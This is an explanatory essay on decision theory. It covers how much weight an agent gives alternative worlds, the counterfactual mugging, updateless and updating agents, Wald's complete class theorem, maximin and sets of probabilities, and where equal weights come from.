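# How much an agent should weight alternative worlds in a decision, and where the weights come from

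## Worlds, policies and weights

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose when it does not know everything that bears on the choice. Some choices would leave the agent worse off in one possible world and better off in another. The right choice then depends on the weight of each world, which is a number for how much that world counts in the decision. In everyday cases the weights are ordinary probabilities and cause little trouble. They are harder to take for granted in a group of thought experiments, most of them from 2009 or later, in which the agent stands to gain only in a world that it already knows is not the actual one.

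### The parts of a decision problem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the parts of a decision with the example of a walker deciding whether to bring an umbrella. The numbers in the table are utilities, which measure how strongly the walker prefers one outcome to another.

| | Rain | No rain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered (5) | dry but encumbered (5) |
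| Leave it at home | wet (0) | dry and free (10) |

The rows are the options. Each column stands for a world, meaning one complete way things might be, including what the agent receives there. What the agent receives can depend on how it chooses, so every world has one entry per option. Strictly, each column groups many worlds that differ only in ways the walker does not care about. Decision theorists usually call the columns "states". Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory made such tables standard, wanted a state to include everything that might be relevant to the agent, according to Thoma's *Decision Theory*.

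Utility is different from money. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that an extra ducat is worth less to a rich man than to a pauper, and most later writers have agreed. Examples below that treat dollars as utilities are simplifications.

A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in every situation it might face, and it is judged as a whole. The term is needed when the agent learns something before it acts. If the walker will hear a forecast of either "rain" or "dry" before leaving, there are two situations with two acts in each, and so four policies: always take the umbrella, never take it, take it only if the forecast is rain, or take it only if the forecast is dry. With no forecast, a policy is just an act. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) call choosing the best policy in advance "ex ante policy optimisation".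 They contrast it with causal decision theory, which ranks acts by their effects. The two can disagree when somebody has predicted the agent's choice.

### The weighted sum

The usual rule is to choose the policy with the largest weighted sum of utilities over worlds. Writing wᵢ for the weight of world i, and uᵢ(π) for the utility that policy π brings in that world, the value of the policy is

V(π) = w₁·u₁(π) + w₂·u₂(π) + … 

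When the weights are probabilities, this formula gives expected utility, and Thoma writes it with a probability in place of each w. If rain has weight 0.6, taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 0.6·0 + 0.4·10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the walker's tastes stay the same but the weights are swapped, leaving it is worth 6 and is the better choice. With equal weights, the options tie.

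Neither the formula nor the word "weight" specifies what the weights are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the probabilities can be read as degrees of belief, as objective chances, or as the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants, and the calculation works on any of these readings.

Only the ratios between weights affect choice. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number k also multiplies every policy's value by k, so the ranking of the policies doesn't change. The walker takes the umbrella whether the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, 6 and 4, or 3 and 2. Making the weights add up to 1 is a convenience, and with two worlds it means a single number specifies both weights.

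Subtracting one policy's value from another's shows something else:

V(π) − V(ρ) = w₁·[u₁(π) − u₁(ρ)] + w₂·[u₂(π) − u₂(ρ)] + … 

A world in which both policies bring the same utility contributes zero to this difference, whatever its weight, so the agent needs weights only for the worlds in which its choice matters. Multiplying all utilities by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them all, changes no choice. The multiplier must be the same in every world, because doubling the utilities in one world alone has the same effect as doubling that world's weight.

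### The counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) introduced the thought experiment that made weights a subject of debate. Omega, a predictor that never lies and can work out what the agent would do, has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, and Omega now asks the agent for $100. It explains that after heads it would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it had predicted that the agent would pay the $100 after tails. Nesov adds that nothing else depends on the answer and that the deal will never be repeated, so reputation and repeat business give the agent no reason to pay.

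Only one situation calls for a choice, the one in which Omega asks for money, so there are two policies.

| | Heads world | Tails world |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 |

The columns divide the worlds only by how the coin fell, because Omega's prediction depends on the agent's policy. If the agent would pay, Omega predicts that it will. Nesov counts dollars as utilities and gives each world a weight of 0.5, so paying is worth 0.5·10,000 − 0.5·100 = $4,950 and refusing is worth $0. But Omega asks for payment only after the coin lands tails, when the agent can no longer receive the $10,000.

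### The break-even weight

How much does the answer depend on the two 0.5s? Suppose that accepting some deal, compared with refusing it, costs c in one world and gains g in another. Let w be the weight on the losing world and 1 − w the weight on the winning one. Accepting is better when

(1 − w)·g > w·c, 

which rearranges to g > w·(g + c), and so to

w < g/(g + c). 

The right-hand side is the break-even weight, at which accepting and refusing are equally good. Accepting is better as long as the losing world counts less than g/c times as much as the winning one. In the mugging, the break-even weight is 10,000/10,100, or about 0.99, so an agent should pay unless the tails world counts more than 100 times as much as the heads world.

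The formula also explains why the choice in the umbrella example can change while the ranking of the outcomes stays the same. At first, leaving the umbrella loses 5 units of utility in the rain and gains 5 in the dry, so the break-even weight on rain is 0.5, and at a weight of 0.6 the walker takes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy then changes the utilities to 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for staying dry without it. Leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. It loses 2 in the rain and gains 4 in the dry, which raises the break-even weight to 4/6, or about 0.67, above the walker's 0.6.

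Doctors use the same calculation. *The threshold model revisited* describes the medical version, which goes back to Pauker and Kassirer, and starts from the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have equal expected utility. Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, uses B for the loss from leaving a sick patient untreated and C for the loss from treating a healthy one, so the threshold probability is C/(B + C). This is the break-even weight on the world in which treatment is the better choice, where the patient is sick. A doctor who is unsure of the weight can order a test, but the agent facing Omega has nothing left to test because it already knows how the coin fell.

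At Nesov's stakes, an agent pays whether it weights the tails world at 0.5, 0.7 or 0.95, and so do agents with almost any weights that give the heads world more than a negligible share. The weights matter more when the prize is smaller and the payment is still $100.

| Prize after heads | Break-even weight on tails | Best policy at equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10,000 | 0.990 | pay |
| $1,000 | 0.909 | pay |
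| $200 | 0.667 | pay |
| $110 | 0.524 | pay |
| $100 | 0.500 | tie |
| $50 | 0.333 | refuse |

With a prize of $110, moving the tails weight from 0.50 to 0.53 reverses the choice. The lopsided prize keeps the deal attractive even to someone for whom the ten-thousandth dollar is worth much less than the first. But it also means that people can assume equal weights for no good reason without noticing.

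Paying can still be the better policy when Omega's predictions are unreliable. If Omega predicts either policy correctly with probability q, an agent that would pay gets the prize with probability q and an agent that would refuse gets it with probability 1 − q, so paying raises the expected prize in the heads world by (2q − 1)·g. At 90 per cent accuracy that is $8,000, and the break-even weight drops only from 0.990 to 0.988. With equal weights, paying is better at any accuracy above 50.5 per cent.

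*Embedded Agency* (2019) presents a card game as equivalent to the mugging, though with less extreme stakes. Alice draws a card that is high or low with equal chance, and she may show it. Bob, who reasons well about how Alice plays, then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, she would like to show it, since Bob would then state 0 and she would lose nothing. But if her policy is to show low cards, a hidden card must be high, so in the high world Bob states 1 and she loses a dollar. If she never shows a card, Bob states 1/2 and she loses 25 cents either way. Secrecy costs her 25 cents in the low world and saves her 75 cents in the high one, so the break-even weight on the low world is 0.75. Equal weights still favour secrecy, but they are much closer to the break-even point than in the mugging.

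### Updating and updateless agents

Two kinds of agent can agree about the coin, the predictor and the payoffs and still answer Omega differently. Both start from a prior, the weights an agent gives to the possible worlds before seeing the evidence. Since the coin is fair, the prior here is 0.5 for each world.

An updating agent gives no weight to worlds its evidence has ruled out. When it learns that the coin fell tails, it gives the heads world a weight of 0 and the tails world a weight of 1. A weight of 1 is above the break-even weight, g/(g + c), so the agent refuses. It would refuse however large the prize g was, because g/(g + c) is always below 1.

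An updateless agent picks the best policy by the weights it had before seeing the evidence, and keeps to it. Its weight on tails is still 0.5, well below 0.99, so it pays. The idea comes from Dai (2009). *Towards a New Decision Theory* presents the mugging as a short program that runs once for each face of the coin. The agent chooses the output that maximises half the utility of one run plus half the utility of the other, and it never discards a run because of what it has seen. The reference entry *updateless decision theory* defines the best policy as the mapping from observations to actions that is best by the agent's prior beliefs.

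Despite its name, an updateless agent does respond to evidence. Dai gives the example of an agent that watches balls being drawn one by one from an urn of five red and five white. Before each draw it states the probability of red, and it is scored on accuracy. The best policy, chosen in advance over all possible orders of drawing, is to state the fraction of red balls among those remaining, which is 5/10 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball. An updating agent would state the same numbers. What the agent states after one sequence of draws doesn't affect its score in worlds with a different sequence, so the best policy can be worked out one situation at a time, using only the worlds in which that situation arises. Updating doesn't change the relative weights those worlds had in the prior. In the mugging, the situations can't be treated separately, because what the agent does after tails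 determines what it receives after heads.

Before the toss, the two agents agree. Neither has evidence against either world, and both would commit to paying if the coin landed tails. Nesov describes a contract that would enforce this commitment by making the agent forfeit $1,000 to a third party if it refuses Omega's request. After tails, even an updating agent would then hand over $100 to avoid losing $1,000. In Nesov's version of the game, however, the agent learns of the game only after the coin has landed, so it can't sign such a contract beforehand. The entry on updateless decision theory describes causal decision theory and its rival, evidential decision theory, as dynamically inconsistent here, since an agent following either would refuse when asked but would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand. People disagree about whether this inconsistency is a fault in the agent or a sensible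 response to new information.

The updateless answer depends on what else is in the prior. A commenter under Nesov's post proposed a second predictor, "No-mega", that pays $10,000 to agents who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent meets No-mega with probability p and otherwise meets Omega with its fair coin. A policy of paying is then worth 4,950·(1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000·p, so refusing is better once p exceeds about 0.33. (A figure of 9/29 in the same discussion comes from entering the loss as a tenth of the prize instead of a hundredth.) The heads and tails worlds have equal weight throughout, but the answer also depends on the weight of a third world that is not in the original problem. A related limit, described in *Embedded Agency*, is that the updateless method makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation it might end up in.

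*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) writes out the sum that favours paying and then asks where the 0.5 weights come from. Before the toss, they come from the fairness of the coin, which the problem specifies. The problem does not specify that the agent should keep using them after seeing tails, and in versions that replace the coin with a mathematical fact, there is no fair toss to base the weights on.

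The payoffs alone do not decide between paying and refusing, because neither policy is better in both worlds. Paying is $10,000 better in the heads world and $100 worse in the tails world. *Two Types of Updatelessness* calls such cases "mixed-upside", meaning that the agent that bears the cost is not the one that gets the benefit. If Omega also refunded the $100 after tails, paying would be better in the heads world and no worse in the tails world, so every agent that gave the heads world any weight would pay.

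## Why a choice across worlds commits the agent to weights

Neither paying nor refusing is better in both worlds of the counterfactual mugging. An agent might choose between them by a rule of thumb or by gut feeling, without assigning weights to the worlds. Its choice will still be the best one under some set of weights, as long as no other option does better in every world. The statistician Abraham Wald proved a general version of this in the 1940s.

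The waste is in picking a dominated policy. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good in every world and better in at least one. Statisticians call an undominated policy "admissible". Economists, who use the same mathematics with people in place of worlds, call it "Pareto optimal".

The argument has four premises:

1. Within each world, utilities measure how good each policy's result is for the agent.
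2. The agent can mix policies, for instance by tossing a coin to decide which of two to follow.
3. The agent judges all its choices together, as one policy.
4. The agent never picks a dominated policy.

The conclusion is that there are weights, none negative and not all zero, by which the agent's policy has the largest weighted sum.

### The picture for two worlds

Carlsmith's *On expected utility, part 4* (2022) illustrates the argument with a farmer who values only apples, at one unit of utility each. The farmer sees an empty field that looks the same whether the farm is normal or weird. On a normal farm, planting apples yields ten apples and planting carrots yields ten carrots. On a weird farm, planting apples yields five carrots and planting carrots yields five apples.

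| Policy | Weird farm | Normal farm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plant apples | 0 | 10 |
| Plant carrots | 5 | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin between them | 2.5 | 5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Each row is a point on a graph, with utility on the weird farm on the horizontal axis and utility on the normal farm on the vertical axis. Mixing the two crops in different proportions gives every point on the straight line from (0, 10) to (5, 0). Mixing in some chance of doing nothing fills the triangle below that line. The triangle is convex, which means that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Mixing always makes the set of available points convex, because a mixture of two policies lies on the line between them.

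A dominating point lies above the point it dominates, to its right, or both. The undominated policies are therefore the ones on the sloping edge, where the farmer can do better on one farm only by doing worse on the other.

Now take any two worlds A and B, and let S be the convex set of available points. Suppose the agent picks an undominated point p = (p_A, p_B). The points that would be better than p in both worlds form a quadrant that starts at p and extends upwards and to the right without end. None of them is in S, since p would then be dominated. The quadrant is convex too, and when two convex sets don't overlap, a straight line can always be drawn between them. Write the line as

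w_A·x + w_B·y = k, 

with S on the side where the sum is at most k and the quadrant on the side where it is at least k. Neither w_A nor w_B can be negative. If w_A were, moving far enough to the right within the quadrant would bring the sum below k. The point p belongs to S, so its sum is at most k, and it is also the corner of the quadrant, so its sum is at least k. Its sum is therefore exactly k, and for every available point s,

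w_A·s_A + w_B·s_B ≤ w_A·p_A + w_B·p_B. 

So p has the largest weighted sum, with w_A and w_B as the weights. Mathematicians call the line a supporting line of S, because it touches S at p and has all of S on one side. With three worlds the line becomes a plane, and with more a hyperplane, but the reasoning is the same.

On the farm, the supporting line along the sloping edge is 2x + y = 10. Scaling its coefficients to add up to 1 gives weights of 2/3 for the weird farm and 1/3 for the normal one, which make every policy on the edge worth 10/3. A farmer who tosses the coin must have exactly these weights, because any others would make one of the two crops better than the mixture. A farmer who plants apples could have any weight on the weird farm up to 2/3, because that policy sits at a corner of the triangle, where many supporting lines fit.

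### Wald's theorem

Wald worked with losses instead of utilities. He called the expected loss of a decision procedure its "risk", which depends on the true state of the world. A procedure that minimises average risk, for some weighting of the possible states, is a "Bayes solution". Wald (1947) showed in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* that, under weak conditions, for any procedure that is not a Bayes solution, some Bayes solution has no higher risk in any state. Statisticians call results of this kind complete class theorems. A class of procedures is complete if every procedure outside it is dominated by one inside it, so a statistician can consider only the procedures inside it without missing a better one.

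Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, gives an example with two states. A statistician takes a fixed number of observations and must decide which of two known distributions, F₁ or F₂, produced them. Either mistake carries a loss of 1. Every Bayes solution has a threshold c, and accepts F₂ if the observations are more than c times as probable under F₂ as under F₁, and F₁ if they are less than c times as probable. The threshold is the weight on F₁ divided by the weight on F₂. Someone who always requires a factor of 20 before accepting F₂ therefore acts as if F₁ had 20 times the weight of F₂, even if they chose 20 out of habit.

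Wald did not think that statisticians must believe in these weights. He wrote that in many problems nobody can assume that a prior distribution over the states exists, and that where one exists, the experimenter usually doesn't know it. He discussed Bayes solutions mainly because he needed them for his theorems.

### Four deals

One choice usually puts only a loose limit on the weights. Paying Omega implies a weight on tails of at most 0.990, and refusing implies a weight of at least 0.990. Several choices together can narrow the range, or leave no weights that fit all of them. In the table, w is the weight on world A and 1 − w is the weight on world B. The last column follows from the break-even formula.

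| World A | World B | Accepting is best if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −10 | +9 | w ≤ 9/19 |
| +9 | −10 | w ≥ 10/19 |
| +10 | −9 | w ≥ 9/19 |
| −9 | +10 | w ≤ 10/19 |

Suppose an agent accepts "lose 10 in A, gain 9 in B". Its weight on A is then at most 9/19, or about 0.47. If it also accepts "gain 9 in A, lose 10 in B", its weight on A must be at least 10/19, or about 0.53. No weight satisfies both conditions. Together, the deals lose the agent 1 in each world (−10 + 9 in A and 9 − 10 in B), so accepting both is dominated by refusing both, even though neither deal is dominated by refusal on its own.

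An agent can't avoid committing to weights by refusing every offer. Suppose it turns down "gain 10 in A, lose 9 in B", which implies a weight on A of at most 9/19, and also turns down "lose 9 in A, gain 10 in B", which implies a weight on A of at least 10/19. No weight meets both conditions, and accepting both offers would have gained the agent 1 in each world.

The two deals that lose 1 in total resemble a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss to whoever accepts it. In Carlsmith's example, someone thinks 30 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if one candidate wins an election, 30 cents is fair for the same ticket on a rival, and 70 cents is fair for a ticket that pays $1 if either wins. If this person sells the two single tickets and buys the combined one, they lose 10 cents whoever wins. An agent can avoid every Dutch book by refusing all trades, as a commenter under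 the essay observed, but the agent that turned down a sure gain of 1 did that and missed the gain. To avoid both sure losses and missed sure gains, an agent has to respond to the size of the stakes in each world, and consistent weights are one way to do that.

### Testing the premises

The argument can fail if the agent can't randomise between policies. In *Complete Class*, Demski considers three policies worth (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1) in two worlds. None dominates another, so the agent could choose (2, 2), but no weights make that policy the best. With equal weights the other two are worth 5.5 each, and with unequal weights one of them is worth more than that. If the agent can toss a fair coin between (1, 10) and (10, 1), its expected value is 5.5 in each world, which dominates (2, 2). With only two policies, the argument works without randomising, because if neither dominates the other,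 each is better in some world, and enough weight on that world makes it the best. The argument therefore applies to an agent facing Omega even if its only options are to pay or refuse.

Relying on coins is also somewhat circular. A mixed policy's utility in a world is an expected utility, so, as Carlsmith points out, the argument already contains some probability before it derives any weights. Demski proposes to treat the coin as part of the world, splitting each world into one where it lands heads and one where it lands tails. But then the coin toss no longer dominates (2, 2), because in half of the smaller worlds it yields a utility of only 1. Something besides dominance has to justify giving the two faces equal weight, and Demski relies on a further theorem by Marcus Pivato about separable preferences. For most purposes this matters little, since almost everyone already accepts probabilities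 of one half for fair coins. Still, the argument only extends weights from coins to other uncertain matters.

The theorem doesn't require utilities in different worlds to share a scale, because the supporting line exists whatever scale each world uses. But the weights mean little without a common scale, since doubling a world's utilities has the same effect as doubling its weight. If the farmer enjoys each apple twice as much on the weird farm, the edge becomes x + y = 10, and the same coin toss implies equal weights instead of 2/3 and 1/3. In Wald's example, a threshold of 20 could come from equal weights if wrongly rejecting F₁ were 20 times as bad as wrongly rejecting F₂. Anyone who claims that an agent weights two worlds equally is therefore also making a claim about how much a unit of utility in one world is worth relative to a unit in the other.

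One way to deal with this is to use a prize the agent values equally in every world. Carlsmith suggests asking whether someone would rather receive it if some claim is true or if a ball drawn from an urn is red, and adjusting the share of red balls until they don't mind which. That share is their weight on the claim. The method fails if the claim affects the value of the prize. Ice cream is worth less to someone whose last sandwich was poisoned, so a person may prefer to receive it if the sandwich was safe than if it was poisoned, even when they are fairly sure it was poisoned. Economists face a similar difficulty with people in place of worlds. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) mentions the problem of comparing one person's utility with another's as a reason economists turn to Pareto optimality.

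The argument from the four deals depends most on the premise that the agent judges its choices together, because each acceptance or refusal was undominated on its own. An agent with consistent weights gets the same answer whether it evaluates deals one at a time or together, since the weighted sum of two deals combined is the sum of their weighted sums. Pruss (2019) notes that the two procedures can give different answers when an agent's probabilities are inconsistent, so such an agent has to choose between them. Adding the deals up also assumes that a gain of 10 is worth the same after a loss of 9 as before it, which is true of utilities that add across deals but often untrue of money.

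Demski has a more basic complaint about arguments from sets of bets. An agent that never meets the bookie never loses anything, and it's unclear why losses in a hypothetical game should change what the agent does in real life. Someone could say the same about the deals above if the agent will only ever see one of them. But suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent is offered "gain 10 in A, lose 9 in B" or "lose 9 in A, gain 10 in B". A policy of accepting whichever offer comes has an expected gain of 0.5 in each world (half of 10 − 9). A policy of refusing gains nothing in either world, so accepting dominates it, even though the agent will only ever face one offer. This version needs no bookie, but it requires the agent to evaluate its whole policy before it knows which offer will come.

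### Maximin, sets of weights and incomplete preferences

The maximin rule is to choose the policy whose worst result is best. Wald stated it in terms of losses, as "minimax", and thought it generally reasonable when the experimenter knows no prior distribution. In the farm example, a maximin agent plants carrots with probability 2/3 and apples with probability 1/3, which gives it an expected 10/3 apples whichever farm it is on. No other policy guarantees as high an expectation, and the agent doesn't need an opinion about which farm it is on.

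However, its policy is also the best one by some weights. Wald showed that, under weak restrictions, a minimax solution is a Bayes solution for the "least favourable" prior, the prior under which even the best policy does worst. In the farm example, these are the weights from the supporting line, 2/3 on the weird farm and 1/3 on the normal one. Suppose planting carrots on the weird farm yields 20 apples instead of 5. The maximin agent then plants carrots with probability 1/3, and its implied weight on the weird farm drops to 1/3. The weight fell because carrots yield more there, even though the weird farm is no less likely or important than before.

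The same instability appears in the mugging. A maximin agent refuses Omega because its worst result is −$100 if it pays and $0 if it refuses. It still refuses when the prize is $1,000,000, which implies a weight on tails of at least 0.9999. But if Omega asked for the money after heads and gave the prize after tails, the agent would refuse again, and the implied weight on heads would be at least 0.9999. The weights maximin implies for each menu of options therefore can't represent a settled view about how much each world counts. Maximin's recommendations also depend on whether the agent judges choices together. An agent that applies it one deal at a time refuses both "gain 10 in A, lose 9 in B" and its mirror image, because each has a worst result of −9, so it misses the sure gain of 1 from accepting both.

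Other writers keep weights but allow an agent to have a range of them. An agent with little evidence might consider every weight on tails between 0.4 and 0.6 reasonable, and prefer one policy to another only if it is better under all of them. This often gives a clear answer. Asked for $100, the agent pays if the prize is $200 and refuses if it is $50. With a prize of $110, the break-even weight of 0.524 is inside the range, so the agent has no preference either way, which seems a fair description of someone who doesn't know what weight to use.

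Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational agent never has such a range. He considers two bets offered one after the other. The first loses $10 if some claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, and the second does the reverse. Together they guarantee $5, yet an agent with a wide enough range may refuse both, because each has an expected loss under some of its weights. Elga thinks refusing both would be irrational. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that his assumptions are too strong, and that an agent with a range of weights can still make reasonable sequences of decisions.

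An agent that considers the two bets as a package accepts both, because together they pay a sure $5, which is better than nothing under every weight in its range. It can still refuse either bet when that is the only one on offer, and it never picks a dominated option from any menu it faces. But no single weight explains all these choices, because refusing the first bet alone implies a weight of at least 0.6 on the claim and refusing the second alone implies at most 0.4. Wald's theorem doesn't rule this out, since it guarantees weights for only one menu at a time. To get a single set of weights for every menu, one has to treat all the agent's possible choices as parts of one policy, as when the coin decided which offer the agent would receive, and an agent that rejects that treatment can keep its range.

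An agent with the most incomplete preferences prefers one policy to another only when the first dominates the second. It allows any weighting of the worlds, so it has no preference between paying and refusing, however large Omega's prize. It doesn't consider them equally good, because then adding a dollar to the prize would make it prefer paying. When it has to act, it still chooses an undominated policy, and some weights fit that policy. But those weights don't explain its choice, and it has no reason to use them again next time.

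### Which weights, and whether they can be zero

The theorem puts almost no limit on which weights an agent should have. Demski makes this point about the version of the theorem for groups of people, where the same proof shows that a group's decision must give its members some weights, but not that the weights must be fair. An agent could weight world A a thousand times as much as world B, or weight them equally, and either way never pick a dominated policy.

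The theorem also does not require an agent to use probabilities it already has. Carlsmith imagines a farmer who is 99 per cent sure of being on the normal farm. Planting apples has an expected value of 9.9 and planting carrots 0.05, but planting carrots is still undominated because nothing else does as well on the weird farm. He adds that almost any act is undominated if the list of worlds is long enough. If there is a world in which gods lavishly reward people for stabbing a pencil into their own eye, then doing so is the best policy under weights that favour that world enough. Ruling it out requires a reason to give that world little weight, which dominance does not provide.

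Some of the weights may be zero. Suppose an agent can choose any pair of non-negative payoffs (x, y) in worlds A and B with x² + y² ≤ 100. The point (10, 0) is undominated, since every other point has less in A. But giving up 0.01 in A gains about 0.45 in B, and giving up 0.0001 gains about 0.045, an even better rate. Any positive weight on B would make some such trade worthwhile, so only a weight of zero on B supports (10, 0). This happens because the edge of the set is curved. With finitely many worlds and finitely many policies to mix, the edges are flat, and some set of positive weights supports every undominated choice.

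An agent with a weight of zero on B is indifferent between (3, 0) and (3, 5), although the second dominates the first. Che and colleagues solve this problem by maximising in rounds. The first round may use some zero weights, each later round chooses among the options still tied for best, and the last round uses only positive weights. They prove that an option is undominated exactly when some such sequence of rounds selects it.

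In the mugging, neither policy dominates the other. Dominance therefore gives the updating agent, which puts zero weight on the heads world, no reason to pay, and it gives the updateless agent no reason to refuse.

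## Is equal care part of the problem or an assumption to defend?

An agent that avoids dominated policies can still weight the heads and tails worlds in almost any way, yet most people who discuss the counterfactual mugging weight them equally. Two participants in an online discussion disagreed about whether equal weighting needs a reason. One suggested starting with the version that uses a physical coin instead of a mathematical fact, and described it as two computer programs that each contain a copy of the other's code. In the paying program, the agent decides whether to give the predictor $10. In the prize program, the predictor gives the agent $100 if the agent pays in the paying program, and nothing otherwise. The agent cares about both programs equally "by fiat", so it maximises the total money it receives across the two. Paying brings a total of $90 and refusing brings nothing, so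 it pays.

The other participant did not object to equal care as part of the problem description, but said that otherwise nobody knows where it comes from. These positions are compatible. If the problem specifies that an agent maximises a total, then we know what the agent wants and only the calculation remains. This also answers the worry about evidence, because an agent that knows it is in the paying program still wants money in the prize program. But the specification gives no reason to use equal weights for an agent or person whose values nobody has specified.

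### Three sources of equal weights

Equal weights can come from the agent's values, as they do in the two programs. They can also come from a stated chance, as with Nesov's fair coin, together with a principle that ties weights to chances. Or someone may write 0.5 for each world simply because there are two and neither stands out.

David Lewis proposed the best-known principle linking belief to chance in 1980 and called it the Principal Principle. Roughly, someone who knows that an outcome has a chance of x should believe in it to degree x. In symbols,

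C(A | X & E) = x, 

where A is the outcome, X is the proposition that the chance of A at a certain time is x, and C gives the degrees of belief that a reasonable agent would have before any evidence. E stands for the agent's other evidence. It has to be admissible, which roughly means that it bears on the outcome only by bearing on its chance. The coin's record in earlier tosses is admissible, so an agent that is already sure the coin is fair should ignore it. A report of how the coin landed is not admissible. In one of Lewis's examples, someone is sure that a coin tossed at noon was fair and learns in the afternoon that it fell heads. That person should be close to certain of heads, even though the chance just before noon was one half.

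The agent facing Omega is in the same position. Before the toss, updating and updateless agents both accept the weight of 0.5 that the Principal Principle gives each world. Once Omega reports tails, the principle no longer supports a belief of 0.5 in heads. But the principle is about belief, not choice, so it doesn't rule out choosing a policy by the earlier beliefs. An updateless agent therefore needs a further premise that it should choose by the beliefs it had, or would have had, before the report.

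Changing the problem shows which source someone is relying on.

| Source of the equal weights | Bias the coin | Change what the agent values | Delete the statement behind the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stipulated values | weights stay equal | weights change | no weights left |
| Stated chance | weights follow the chance | weights stay equal, utilities change | weights depend on evidence about the coin |
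| Unstated default | weights stay equal | weights stay equal | nothing to delete |

Suppose Omega's coin lands tails 99.5 per cent of the time. At Nesov's stakes, an agent that takes its weights from the coin's chances values paying at 0.005·10,000 − 0.995·100 = −$49.50, so it refuses. An agent that maximises the total over two programs still gets $9,900 by paying, because its calculation ignores the coin's chances. Most people who favour paying Omega would probably change their answer for a coin this biased. If so, they were relying on the chances, and equal weights were never a separate assumption.

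The "alien abduction edition" of *Counterfactual Mugging* (2010) helps separate how likely a world is from how much an agent cares about it, though the post presents the case as a misreading of the mugging. Omega has kidnapped the agent and an alien and tossed a coin to decide which of them gets to choose. The chooser can give up an arm so that both go home, or keep it and let the other captive die. The coin's fairness doesn't determine how much the alien's life matters to the agent compared with its own arm. In the original mugging, people assume that a dollar after heads is worth as much to the agent as a dollar after tails. But an agent that felt as distant from its heads-world self as from the alien could accept that the chance was 0.5 and still value that self's money at a tenth of its own. It would pay for a prize of $10,000 but refuse for any prize below $1,000. Its choices alone wouldn't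 show whether it had given the heads world a lower weight or the money there a lower utility, because both have the same effect on what it chooses.

The deletion test can be applied to a real text. Nesov wrote that the coin was fair, but the reference entry on the mugging at LessWrong, the forum where he posted it, says only that Omega flips a coin. Readers who fill in 0.5 are drawing on their experience of coins, which is decent evidence about coins that people toss but perhaps weaker evidence about a coin tossed by a being that can predict human choices. If the prize is $10,000, this doubt changes the decision only if it raises the weight on tails above 0.99, but if the prize is $110, a small increase could be enough.

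Without the stipulation, the two programs provide much less basis for setting the weights. Counting each program once would restore equal weights, but the weights would then depend on how many programs the author happened to write. If the prize is $15 instead of $100, paying yields a total gain of $5 with one paying program and one prize program. Adding a second copy of the paying program turns that gain into a $5 loss, even though the prize and the request are the same.

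### Why count a world that did not happen?

When Omega asks for money, the agent knows that the coin fell tails. Chris Leong asked in 2019 why the heads world should then have any weight. An agent that refuses to pay can agree that refusing would have cost it $10,000 if the coin had landed heads, but deny that this matters now. Reminding it of the prize is therefore not an argument for paying. It also seems consistent for the agent to care about other versions of itself only if, for all it knows, it might be one of them. People can imagine an agent that enjoys hammer blows to the head, so it's hard to see why they couldn't imagine one that is indifferent to worlds that did not happen.

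Paying does better on average only if the average includes the heads world, and whether to include it is the point in dispute, so the higher average can't settle the question. An experiment wouldn't settle it either. If many agents faced Omega's fair coin, those that pay would gain an average of $4,950 over all the runs and lose $100 in every run that landed tails. The experimenter would still have to decide which of these figures measures success.

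Some replies instead give the heads world a little weight because of uncertainty about which decision theory is correct. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 1 in 50 chance that it should choose updatelessly. If paying is worth $4,950 on the updateless view and −$100 on the updating view, its expected value is 4,950/50 − 100·(49/50) = $1. This effectively gives the heads world a weight of 0.01 and the tails world 0.99, just below the tails weight of 0.9901 at which paying breaks even. This may be sound advice for someone who meets Omega, but it gives no reason to think the updateless view is correct. It also assumes that a dollar counts for as much on one view as on the other.

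Another argument for paying depends on how Omega makes its prediction. If Omega runs a detailed simulation of the agent, the agent can't be sure that it isn't the simulated one. If it is the simulated one, the coin really landed heads, and its answer decides whether the original agent gets $10,000. A chance of about 1 per cent of being the simulation is enough to make paying worthwhile. But the money would go to the original, so an agent that wants money only for the copy making the choice still has no reason to pay. Omega might also predict the choice without creating a second copy.

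Repetition can also justify paying. According to LessWrong's entry, Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that most people would say yes if Omega regularly asked such questions. Over 1,000 fair tosses, an agent known to pay can expect about 500 prizes and 500 payments, all in the same world, so the weights are frequencies. Even an updating agent then has a reason to pay, because paying now brings prizes later. Nesov ruled this out by specifying that the deal happens only once.

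### Committing in advance

People generally agree that an agent should commit to paying if it gets the chance before the toss. The dispute is about an agent that never made a commitment. One argument that it should still pay is that anyone thinking about decision theory is comparing methods of choice in advance. The agent isn't yet facing Omega, the coin could still land either way, and by the agent's present beliefs a method that pays does better.

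New information can change a plan without any inconsistency. A man walking to a shop turns back when he hears that it has closed. It would be odd, though, if he had planned to keep walking even in that case and then turned back. An updating agent does something similar when it plans to pay Omega after tails and then refuses. Someone could answer that the agent's preferences have changed along with its information. On that view, the agent regrets its future refusal in advance and would change its future self if it could.

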